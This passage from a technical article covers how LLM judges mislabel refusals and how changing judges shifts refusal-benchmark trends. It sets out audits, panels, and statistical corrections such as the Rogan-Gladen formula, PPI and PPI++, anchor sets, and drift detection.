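The faulty substitute judge in the RefusalBench side study also affected models unevenly. Weidener and colleagues found errors in its assessments of responses from Mistral, Nova Pro and DeepSeek R1. These errors left the findings for Anthropic's models unchanged but inflated refusal rates for other developers' models. Researchers who had checked the judge only on Claude's responses might have missed the problem.

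In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how one feature of style affects judges. They put a stock apology in front of a response, changed nothing else, and asked 11 judge models which version was safer. The correct answer was always a tie. On a scale from −100 to 100, where a positive score means the judge preferred the version with the apology, GPT-4o scored 83 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 97. Command R Plus was almost neutral at −2, and Command R scored −49.

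The effect was smaller in a more realistic test where the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding the apology to one model's responses raised its win rate by 13 points with GPT-4o as the judge and lowered it by 8 points with Command R. These judges are now old, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked them about safety, not refusal. But refusals often begin with an apology, so a similar bias in a refusal judge would matter most for models that apologise and then help. Judges that agreed more with human labels were not reliably less sensitive to such features, so a judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

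The reason a model gives for refusing can matter too. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared users' choices with those of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on about 50,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama. The gap was smaller for technical refusals, such as a model explaining that it has no access to current news, which won 16% of the time with users, 27% with GPT-4o and 24% with Llama. These figures measure preferences between answers and can't be converted into error rates for a refusal judge, but they suggest that a judge may treat two refusals differently because of their wording.

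Judges also differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *UDHRBench*, the Grok and Gemini judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, and the ChatGPT judge did the reverse. SpeechMap switched from an OpenAI judge to a Grok judge, but it used them for a different task than *UDHRBench* did, and the versions may have differed too.

Two judges with similar accuracy can still produce different rates. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested how well judges could tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. GLM-5.3 was right 96.7% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 96.5%, but 87% of GLM's errors were too lenient, compared with 54% of Haiku's. By those figures, GLM's errors would raise the share of answers it passed by about 2.4 points, and Haiku's by about 0.3. Both judges did much worse on ambiguous items, where GLM's accuracy was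 62% and Haiku's was 70%. A change of judge can therefore shift the measured rate more for a model that gives many ambiguous responses than for one that either helps or declines outright.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several safety judges with human labels and found that their accuracy also varied with the model that had written the responses.

### When high agreement means little

The type of request also affects how well judges agree, and the usual measure of agreement can hide this. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges several questions about each response, including whether it was a refusal. In English, the judges agreed about refusal 95.5% of the time on requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, and 99.8% of the time on requests for advice in regulated fields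 such as finance and for automated decisions about people.

The second result is less informative than the first, even though it looks better, because that set had almost no refusals. Krippendorff's alpha adjusts agreement for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It was 0.90 for the first set and only 0.40 for the second. Alpha can itself be unstable when one label is very common, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both alpha and raw agreement.

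A new judge can agree with the old one on almost every response and still change the refusal rate. Suppose an over-refusal benchmark has 1,000 responses, of which 10 are refusals, and the old judge labels exactly those 10 as refusals. A new judge that never labelled anything a refusal would agree with the old one 99% of the time, but the measured refusal rate would fall from 1% to zero. Maintainers who looked only at agreement would approve the new judge. They would notice the failure if they also tested it on known refusals.

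### A false decline under an existing test

Even when the judge stays the same, its labelling errors can create an apparent trend if a new model produces more of the responses that it mislabels. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, the "not_unsafe" score on difficult prompts about hate fell from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.868 for GPT-5.5, an apparent decline in safety. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text with disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations, so the test had counted acceptable responses as violations.

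OpenAI does not report how the earlier models handled those requests. If they refused more of them, GPT-5.5 did behave differently, but without breaking the rules. The table still gives the score as 0.868, with the explanation in a note, so anyone who copied only the number into a trend would record a decline without OpenAI's explanation for it.

The extremism score fell by the same 7.5 points, from 1.000 to 0.925, but has no such note. OpenAI says only that most of the declines were not statistically significant. Developers have more reason to investigate a bad result than a good one, so an error that raised a score might go unnoticed.

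### Three ways a judge can change

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines what happens when a judge is replaced by the next version in the same model family. The old and new versions of three open-weight models scored 348 machine-learning research proposals under the same instructions. The proposals were derived from conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed. The judges gave numerical scores, so the study did not test refusal labels.

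They write the score that judge version $v$ gives to proposal $x$ as

$$s_v(x)=g_v\big(w_v^{\top}z(x)+b_v\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of the judge's assessments of the proposal on qualities such as soundness and novelty, and $w_v$ is the weight it gives to each. The constant $b_v$ makes the judge more generous or more severe overall. The function $g_v$ turns the total into a score, and a higher total normally gives a higher score. A new version can change any of the last three parts:

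- **Origin.** If only $b_v$ changes, every proposal moves by the same amount on the underlying scale and their order stays the same. Maintainers can calibrate, which means converting old scores to the new scale with a formula.
- **Order.** If the weights $w_v$ change, some proposals overtake others. No formula can convert the scores, because two proposals with the same old score may now deserve different ones. Maintainers have to rescore the old material with the new judge.
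- **Resolution.** If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, good and bad proposals get the same score. Calibration can't restore the lost distinctions, so maintainers should withhold the new judge.

Each of the three model families mainly showed one kind of change. The table gives the average shift, in standard deviations (SD), on proposals outside the anchor set, and the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed.

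| New judge | Average shift | Change in the top 30% | Main kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | Origin |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, with an interval that includes zero | 39% | Order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | Resolution |

These results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They also show that an average shift can hide opposite changes on weak and strong proposals. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third, so most of the change cancelled out in the average.

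Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each one. Rewording the instructions restored some variation in the scores, and the same model could tell good code reviews from bad ones. The failure therefore depended on the combination of model, instructions and task, so a judge that works on one benchmark may fail on another.

The categories overlap. Zhang and Yang had each judge score the proposals twice to see how much the rankings changed by chance, and all three new versions changed the rankings by more than chance did. Even for Qwen, where the shift was fairly uniform, a linear formula removed less than 8% of the variation in shifts between proposals. Calibration could bring Qwen's average close to the right value while leaving many individual scores wrong.

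### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose a test for maintainers to run before they adopt a new judge. It uses a small anchor set with clean, flawed and ordinary examples from the benchmark's own subject, and takes about 200 calls. For scale, scoring 48 anchors twice with both judges would take 192. The maintainers then go through three checks in order:

1. If more than half of the new judge's scores are the same value, or it separates clean from flawed examples by less than 0.30 SD, they withhold it.
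2. If the old and new judges' rankings agree less with each other than each judge's rankings agree with its own on a second run, they rescore the old material or keep the old judge.
3. If neither problem appears but the judges put more than 10% of the anchors on different sides of the pass mark, they calibrate.

The order matters because calibrating a judge that has stopped distinguishing between examples would produce plausible numbers with no information in them.

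The evidence for the audit is limited. Zhang and Yang formalised the thresholds after they had seen most of their data, then tried them on two further pairs of judges. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the audit recommended calibration. On the larger pool, disagreement about which proposals passed was 33% before calibration and 19% after, so the advice was sound, but much of the disagreement remained. The shift measured on the anchors was also too small, at 0.45 SD compared with 0.73 SD on the pool. With Gemma, it was too large, at 0.30 SD compared with 0.11. The audit also recommended calibration for a change between two DeepSeek models, but the researchers did not test that advice on the pool.

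All of these judges were models from one developer. In a side check, Zhang and Yang found that switching to a judge from a different model family was at least as disruptive. SpeechMap switched to a judge from a different family.

### Applying the audit to refusals

The thresholds would need to change for a refusal benchmark. SpeechMap's judges label about 64% of responses "complete", so even a perfect judge would fail the rule that no single value may account for more than half of responses. Testing whether the judge still separates known refusals from known non-refusals would be a better check for lost resolution. Ranking individual responses also helps little when there are only two or three labels, because most responses tie. Maintainers could instead count, for each model, how many anchors change label in each direction.

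The difference between shifting the scale's origin and changing the models' order still applies. If a new judge required more help before labeling a response "complete", every model's "complete" share would fall or stay the same, and the share would fall most for models with many borderline responses. A single change in strictness can therefore shift models' shares by different amounts.

A change in strictness alone can't raise some models' rates and lower others' by several points. SpeechMap's shifts of +10.6 and −8.0 points therefore imply that the two judges weigh features of the responses, such as quality or caveats, differently. Under Zhang and Yang's rules, that calls for rescoring, which SpeechMap did.

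### Better judges and panels of judges

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tests whether upgrading to a stronger judge reliably helps with these problems. It compares Qwen3 judges with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7, on sets of answers that people had already judged. In most of the tests, the judge had to choose the better of two answers.

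Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Both were between the smallest Qwen model and the next, where accuracy on one dataset rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. On another dataset, the largest Qwen model was slightly less accurate (76.9%) than the smallest (77.9%). No MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before it, and M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on one dataset when the two answers swapped places. There is therefore little reason to expect better labels on a particular benchmark just because a judge is a newer version.

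Another approach is to use several judges and take the majority label. If three judges are each right with probability $p$ and err independently, the majority is right with probability $3p^2-2p^3$. With $p=0.8$, that is 89.6%.

Judges tend to find the same responses difficult, however. Yang and colleagues allow for this by letting the probability of a correct verdict, $q$, vary from one item to the next. They assume that $q$ follows a beta distribution with mean $p$, and use $\rho$ for the correlation between errors. For a panel of three, accuracy is then

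$$A_3=3E[q^2]-2E[q^3]$$

where, with $s=1/\rho-1$,

$$E[q^2]=\frac{p(ps+1)}{s+1},\qquad E[q^3]=E[q^2]\,\frac{ps+2}{s+2}$$

With $p=0.8$ and $\rho=0.7$, the panel is right 80.5% of the time, so the two extra judges add half a point. When Yang and colleagues took repeated votes from a single judge on one dataset, the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models and above 0.94 for Qwen models. On two datasets, the formula for independent errors was off from the panels' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 and 9.3 points, compared with 0.8 and 0.4 for the version that allows for correlation.

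The smallest Qwen judge is a less persuasive example. Its accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. A judge that is wrong more than half the time wouldn't benefit from independent votes either, so the small gain doesn't show that correlation between votes limited the improvement.

Yang and colleagues found that panels of different models did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language-model judges on 84 items that one model had confidently misjudged. The judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that carefully chosen panels agreed better with people and were less sensitive to features such as apologies, but even the best panel was still affected by them.

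Some panels of judges modestly outperform a single judge. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a panel of six scored about 0.85 on a measure of how well judges distinguish faulty medical actions from sound ones, while the best single judge scored 0.81.

For a benchmark that runs in rounds, a panel also limits how much replacing one judge can change the results. If three judges choose between two labels and the maintainers replace one judge, the majority label can change only where the other two disagree. If those two agree on 95% of responses, the replacement can change at most 5% of the labels. Those are likely to be mostly mixed responses, so the rate for a model that often hedges could still move much more than the average.

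## Checking and correcting for a change of judge

Maintainers who replace a judge, or one member of a panel, can keep old and new rounds comparable in three ways. They can have the new judge relabel every stored response, have it relabel a random sample from each model, or have both judges label an anchor set that people have already labelled. Relabelling everything gives the strongest comparison and the anchor set gives the weakest, but maintainers need human labels to tell which judge is right.

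### Relabelling every stored response

Full rejudging, which SpeechMap carried out, uses one judge to relabel the responses from every round. The maintainers then recompute each past rate from the new labels instead of estimating it. The main cost is judge calls. At SpeechMap's price of $0.66 per model, relabelling 269 models would cost about $178. The same amount would have paid for only 18 models with its old judge. Rejudging also requires an archive of each prompt and full response, along with any record of filter blocks and errors.

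Rejudging removes the difference between the two judges, but it assumes that the new judge is equally accurate on old and new models. If the new judge labels garbled text as compliance, as SpeechMap suggests Grok may do, it will understate refusals by small early models and distort the trend. If the old judge is still available, the maintainers can run it on the new round as well. A change between rounds that appears under both judges is less likely to come from either judge's errors.

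### Relabelling a sample from each model

When the archive is large or the judge expensive, the maintainers can draw a random sample of each model's old responses, have the new judge label them, and adjust the old rate by the average change:

$$\hat R = R_{\text{old}}+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(J_{\text{new}}(i)-J_{\text{old}}(i)\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of responses in the sample, and each $J$ is that judge's label for response $i$ (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise). Suppose a model had a refusal rate of 30%. In a sample of 200 responses, the new judge removes the refusal label from 4 and adds it to 12. The net gain is 8 in 200, or 4 percentage points, so the adjusted rate is 34%.

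The adjustment is more precise than a fresh rate from the sample alone, because most labels don't change. In SpeechMap's archive, 3.8% of responses gained or lost the "complete" label. For a model with that share of changes, a sample of 200 responses would give a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points for the adjusted "complete" share, compared with about 6.7 points for a fresh one. Each model needs its own sample, because a sample from the whole archive would measure only the average shift, and SpeechMap's average hid shifts of up to ten points in individual models.

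Large school assessments use the same design when new people mark the same written questions years later. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what US pupils know, gives its current scorers a pool of answers from an earlier assessment and compares the new scores with the old ones. NAEP requires this step for its science tests, as statistical evidence that scoring is comparable across years. In 2020, scorers re-marked reading answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012, and the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) published the results for each item in *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. NCES also calculates an intraclass correlation and Cohen's kappa for such items, because no single measure of agreement works well for every kind of question.

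Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022), showed that two common statistics, the share of exact agreement and the t-statistic for the difference in means, can mislead when calculated on such samples of rescored papers. Reweighting the table of old and new scores gives each statistic the correct expected value, but the usual significance tests may still not apply. They note that the same holds when a scoring engine did the original marking.

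If a refusal benchmark's maintainers deliberately include extra refusals in the sample they relabel, a simple count of changed labels can give the wrong change in the refusal rate. Suppose an old round has 300 refusals and 700 other responses, and the new judge relabels 100 of each. It changes 10 of the refusals to non-refusals and 5 of the others to refusals. A simple count gives a net loss of 5 refusals in 200, a fall of 2.5 percentage points. But the 10 changes represent 30 in the full round and the 5 changes represent 35, so the rate rises by half a point.

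### Comparing both judges with human labels

An anchor set takes human time to label, but much of that work is done only once. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a new judge doesn't require new human labels if it can label the existing set. The maintainers can then estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity and use the estimates to correct the published rates.

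This is the weakest basis for a comparison because it assumes each judge makes errors at the same rate on the anchors as on the responses in the round. Anchors from models that respond plainly may be a poor guide to a judge's errors on models that apologise and then help. People also have to apply the same rule for mixed responses each time they label new anchors, or the standard will change.

How the maintainers choose anchors also affects the estimates. Suppose 30% of responses are refusals and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If people label 200 responses that the judge flagged and 200 that it didn't, a simple count will give a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 89%. This is because the sample contains too many flagged responses, which include both the refusals the judge caught and its false alarms. The maintainers can avoid this by choosing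 anchors at random, or by weighting each group by its share of the round.

### When nobody kept the old responses

If the old responses are gone, the new judge can't relabel them. The maintainers' options depend on what else survives.

- **The old judge still runs.** It can label the new round's responses, so that the two rounds share a judge. The maintainers should do this early. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, lost access to one of 12 judges partway through a study of essay grading, when its provider restricted it as a legacy model.
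- **The old models still run.** The maintainers can send them the prompts again and have the new judge label the answers. This works best for downloadable weights with recorded settings, since a hosted model may have changed or acquired a new filter.
- **The old judge's error rates survive.** The correction formula needs only the published rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so a saved file of its labels on the anchor set is enough.
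- **Only the published rate survives.** The maintainers can still calculate a range. If the old round reported 30%, and its judge had a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 90%, the true rate was between 22.2% and 35.3%, before sampling error. If they can't defend any such limits, they should mark a break in series.

### Deriving the correction formula

Let $\theta$ be the true refusal rate, meaning the share of responses that people would label as refusals. Let $p$ be the rate that the judge reports, $Se$ its sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The judge flags a share $Se$ of the true refusals and wrongly flags a share $1-Sp$ of everything else, so

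$$p=Se\,\theta+(1-Sp)(1-\theta)$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives

$$p-(1-Sp)=(Se+Sp-1)\,\theta$$

and dividing gives the correction:

$$\theta=\frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's J, applied here to the judge instead of the model. If J is 0, the judge's labels contain no information about $\theta$ and the formula divides by zero.

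Suppose two rounds both report a refusal rate of 30%, but with different judges.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Correction | 0.25 / 0.85 | 0.20 / 0.87 |
| Corrected rate | 29.4% | 23.0% |

Each judge flagged 300 of 1,000 responses as refusals, so the reported rate stayed at 30%, but the true rate fell 6.4 percentage points, from 29.4% to 23.0%. In the old round, the judge caught 265 of 294 true refusals and wrongly flagged 35 other responses. In the new round, the judge caught 223 of 230 true refusals and wrongly flagged 77 other responses.

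### How certain the corrected change is

The correction adds uncertainty, because the maintainers have only estimates of each judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, give the variance of the corrected rate as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

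Here $n$ is the number of responses in the round, $m_0$ is the number of anchors that people labelled as non-refusals, and $m_1$ is the number they labelled as refusals. The first term in the numerator reflects the limited number of responses, and the other two reflect the limited number of anchors. A poor judge makes the denominator smaller, which increases the contribution of all three terms.

Suppose each round in the example has 1,000 responses, and each judge has its own independent set of 200 refusals and 200 non-refusals. The standard errors are 2.25 points for the old round and 2.53 for the new one. The standard error of the change is the square root of the sum of their squares, 3.39 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated change, from −13.1 to +0.2 points. A fall is the more likely explanation, but the data are barely compatible with no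 change.

About half of that variance comes from the anchors. If the maintainers knew both judges' error rates exactly, the interval would run from −11.1 to −1.8. Without any correction, they would report a change of zero, plus or minus 4.0 points, an interval that excludes the corrected estimate.

Lee and colleagues also show how to use a fixed number of anchors more efficiently. When the judge is fairly accurate, the best split is roughly

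$$m_0\approx\left(\frac1p-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-Sp}{1-Se}}\;m_1$$

For the new judge, this means 324 labels on non-refusals and 76 on refusals, because most of the uncertainty comes from its false alarms. For the old judge, it means 249 on non-refusals and 151 on refusals. With those splits, the interval runs from −12.7 to −0.2 and no longer includes zero. The conclusion is fragile because it depends on how the maintainers divided the same 800 labels, so they should report the whole interval and not only whether it includes zero.

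Both judges will usually label the same anchors. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the errors in their estimated sensitivity and specificity partly cancel, and the interval for the change is narrower than the one from the formula for independent sets. A bootstrap can account for this by recalculating the change many times on random resamples of the data, keeping both judges' labels for each anchor together.

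For small anchor sets, Lee and colleagues recommend adding one correct and one incorrect label to each count before calculating the interval, along with some smaller adjustments. In their simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the adjusted 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

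### Why rare refusals are a problem

Many current models refuse very few harmless prompts, so even an accurate judge can flag more false refusals than real ones. Suppose the true refusal rate is 1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. In 10,000 responses there are 100 refusals, of which the judge flags 90. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 responses that aren't refusals. The measured rate is therefore 1.89%, nearly double the true one, and over half of the flagged responses aren't refusals.

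The formula recovers the true rate of 1% if the maintainers know the specificity exactly. With 200 non-refusals in the anchor set, they would expect the judge to make two errors. If it makes none, they will estimate the specificity at 100% and the refusal rate at 2.1%. If it makes four, they will estimate the specificity at 98% and the refusal rate at −0.1%, which is impossible. The chances of no errors and of four or more are each about one in seven.

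When refusal rates are low, it works better to have people read every response the judge flags. In this example they would read 189 responses and confirm 90 refusals, which removes the false alarms. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.90 gives an estimated 100 refusals, or 1% of responses. Measuring the sensitivity on an anchor set of 200 refusals would put it between about 0.86 and 0.94, so the estimated rate would vary only from about 0.96% to 1.05%, apart from sampling error in the round itself.

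### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula tries to describe how the judge goes wrong. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) only measures how far off the judge is on average. People label a random sample of responses from the round, and the maintainers subtract the judge's average error on that sample from its rate on the rest:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat Y_j-Y_j\big)$$

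Here $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's label for response $j$, $Y_j$ is the human label, and $m$ is the size of the sample. Suppose the judge labels 30% of the round's responses as refusals. If it labels 62 responses in a sample of 200 as refusals and people label 52, the estimate is 30% minus 5 points, or 25%. This is the same adjustment as in rejudging a sample, with human labels in place of the new judge's.

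A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the judge:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}}=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p-\hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

$\bar Y$ is the refusal rate in the sample according to the human labels, and $\hat p_{\text{sample}}$ is the judge's rate on the same responses. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge and uses only the human labels. The maintainers choose the $\lambda$ that gives the smallest variance, and this $\lambda$ is lower when the judge is less accurate.

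Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples, unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ has a smaller variance still. The proof assumes that the labelled responses are a random sample of the round. The table applies each method to the worked example, with 1,000 judged responses and 400 human labels per round. It assumes that every method gives the same estimate, a fall of 6.4 points.

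| Method | Human labels in each round | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 200 refusals, 200 non-refusals | −13.1 to +0.2 |
| Correction formula | 400 at random | −12.7 to −0.1 |
| Human labels alone | 400 at random | −12.5 to −0.3 |
| PPI | 400 at random | −11.9 to −1.0 |
| PPI++ | 400 at random | −10.8 to −2.1 |

The correction formula does slightly worse here than using the human labels alone. To do better, it needs an accurate judge, many judged responses and a refusal rate that isn't too close to 0 or 100%. Lee and colleagues calculate the range of true refusal rates where the formula does better, assuming unlimited judged responses. The range is about 17% to 83% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and about 6% to 94% if both are 95%.

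The difference between methods is larger when the judge is poor. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on user votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, and used 10% of the votes to correct two judges. On average, the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with the correction formula. These judges were barely better than chance in some comparisons, so the gain for a good refusal judge would be closer to the one in the table.

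### When to use which method

PPI needs a random sample of the responses whose refusal rate it is correcting. If the maintainers instead use an old anchor set where half the responses are refusals, PPI gives the wrong answer. In the worked example, the new judge would flag 53.5% of those anchors, 3.5 points more than people did. PPI would subtract 3.5 points from the judge's 30% and give an estimate of 26.5%, when the true rate is 23.0%.

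The correction formula handles this case well, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many refusals the anchor set contains. In simulations by Lee and colleagues where the true rate differed between the anchors and the round, the formula stayed unbiased but PPI did not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same weakness as PPI's in its own method, which converts a judge's continuous scores into estimates of the true outcome. That method used labels more efficiently than the correction formula, but when the share of positive examples in the calibration set was 30% or 70%, its estimates were off by 14 points, while the formula's average bias stayed below 0.7 points.

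Maintainers who can label a fresh random sample in each round should therefore use PPI++. The correction formula is more useful when only the published rate is available for an old round, or when the same anchors must be reused across several rounds. Both methods fail when refusals are rare, since a random sample of 200 responses would contain only about two refusals at a true rate of 1%.

### When error rates differ between models

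The correction fails most seriously when a judge is more accurate on some models than on others. Suppose the new judge's specificity is 0.90 on the anchors but only 0.85 on a new model that hedges more. If the model's true refusal rate is 23%, the judge will report 33.9%, and the formula will correct that to 27.4%. This 4.4-point error would hide most of the fall in the worked example. Adding more anchors of the same kind would reduce the estimate's uncertainty but not remove the error.

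Fiedler found a large difference in one judge's J between two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. He tested them on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, whose answer key gives each model's true accuracy. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

The judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the correction formula with one shared set of error rates moved the estimate further from the true figure, to 33.0 points behind, and the 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points behind excluded the true figure. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++, which used labels from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 also missed the true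 figure.

Recognising a refusal is usually easier than marking a biology answer, so refusal judges should rarely do this badly. But the judges in SpeechMap and RefusalBench also treated models differently, which matters because a trend compares older models with newer ones. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval for the difference in J between models. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against using the same error rates for every model.

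A shared correction can give a wrong result even when the interval for the difference in J includes zero. In mathematics, that interval included zero for both judges, and the two models were almost equally accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

J can also be the same for two models whose error rates differ. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on model A, and a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 on model B, so that J is 0.70 for both. If each model refuses 20% of prompts, the judge will label 34% of A's responses and 24% of B's as refusals. Correcting both with the average error rates gives 27.1% and 12.9%, a gap of 14 points between two models that refuse at the same rate. The maintainers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity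 separately.

The safest design is to have people label a random sample of responses from every model and apply PPI++ to each model separately. With 30 models and 100 labels each, this requires 3,000 labels per round. A compromise that needs fewer labels is to group models that write in similar ways, or to use a joint regression that shares information across models.

### What anchors recovered in an essay-grading study

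Sunkavalli's study shows how much a change of judge version can matter and how well anchors correct for it. Twelve judge models each graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges included five pairs of older and newer models from the same developer, and in every pair the two models differed in severity by more than chance would explain.

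| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched its essay grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its average score fall by 133 points even if its pupils wrote as well as before. When Sunkavalli calibrated each version on 100 essays with human scores, the expected decline shrank to 0.1 points. That is an average over many random selections of those essays, and a single school's result would typically be within 13 points of it.

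Detecting a shift takes far fewer essays. With 20 anchor essays that both versions had graded, a paired test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Sunkavalli preregistered the tests for shifts but added the tests of these remedies afterwards, so the evidence for the remedies is more tentative. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, and its software may account for part of the shifts.

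Twenty anchors would detect much less on a refusal benchmark, because a refusal label either changes or stays the same, while an essay score can move by any amount. For 20 anchors to show a significant shift in a simple sign test at the 5% level, at least six labels would have to change, even if all of them changed in the same direction. That is 30% of the set, and SpeechMap's judges disagreed on only 5% of the archive. A refusal benchmark therefore needs hundreds of anchors, including many of the mixed responses on which judges tend to differ.

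Anchoring corrected the average grade better than the individual grades. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1% before calibration. After calibration on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong. Refusal labels are similar to these pass/fail results, so the labels behind a corrected rate don't reliably show which prompts a model has stopped refusing.

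### Telling a drifting judge from a drifting system

The methods so far assume that the maintainers know when the judge changed. But a hosted judge can change without notice, even partway through a round. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes a way to detect this for companies that continuously monitor an AI product with a judge model. When scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter.

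The method uses a fixed set of human-labeled anchors. While scoring new responses, the judge also scores an anchor at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones changes, the judge must have changed.

To decide when the gap has moved too far, the method keeps a running total that starts at 1. Each new anchor score multiplies the total by

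$$e_i=1+\lambda_i\,(g_0-g_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $g_0$ is the average gap at the start. The weight $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier anchors. This total grows if the judge becomes harsher, and a mirror-image total grows if it becomes more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, $e_i$ averages 1 and the total has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however often anyone checks. With five rating scales and two directions there are ten totals, so the overall risk of a false alarm is at most 10%.

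A second test of the same kind monitors the product's scores. The method attributes the change to the judge if the anchor test raises an alarm before the product test does, or within a set number of responses afterwards (the guard window). If only the product test raises an alarm, or the anchor test raises one after the guard window, the method attributes the change to the product.

Li compared this method with what he describes as standard industry practice, a z-test on a rolling window that the monitoring software repeats after every observation. Each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, so repeating it hundreds of times makes at least one false alarm likely. When nothing had changed, the z-test raised false alarms in 75% of simulated streams built from human-rated assistant answers and 67% of those built from summaries. Li's method did so in 3% of streams on both datasets. Page–Hinkley,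 a more careful classical test, had similarly few false alarms (8% and 3%) but missed most real changes to a slightly more lenient judge.

That change was a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five responses, Li's method detected the switch in all 60 runs on the assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. It never misclassified the switch as a change in the product, but this was an easy test because the product monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge mostly gave higher ones.

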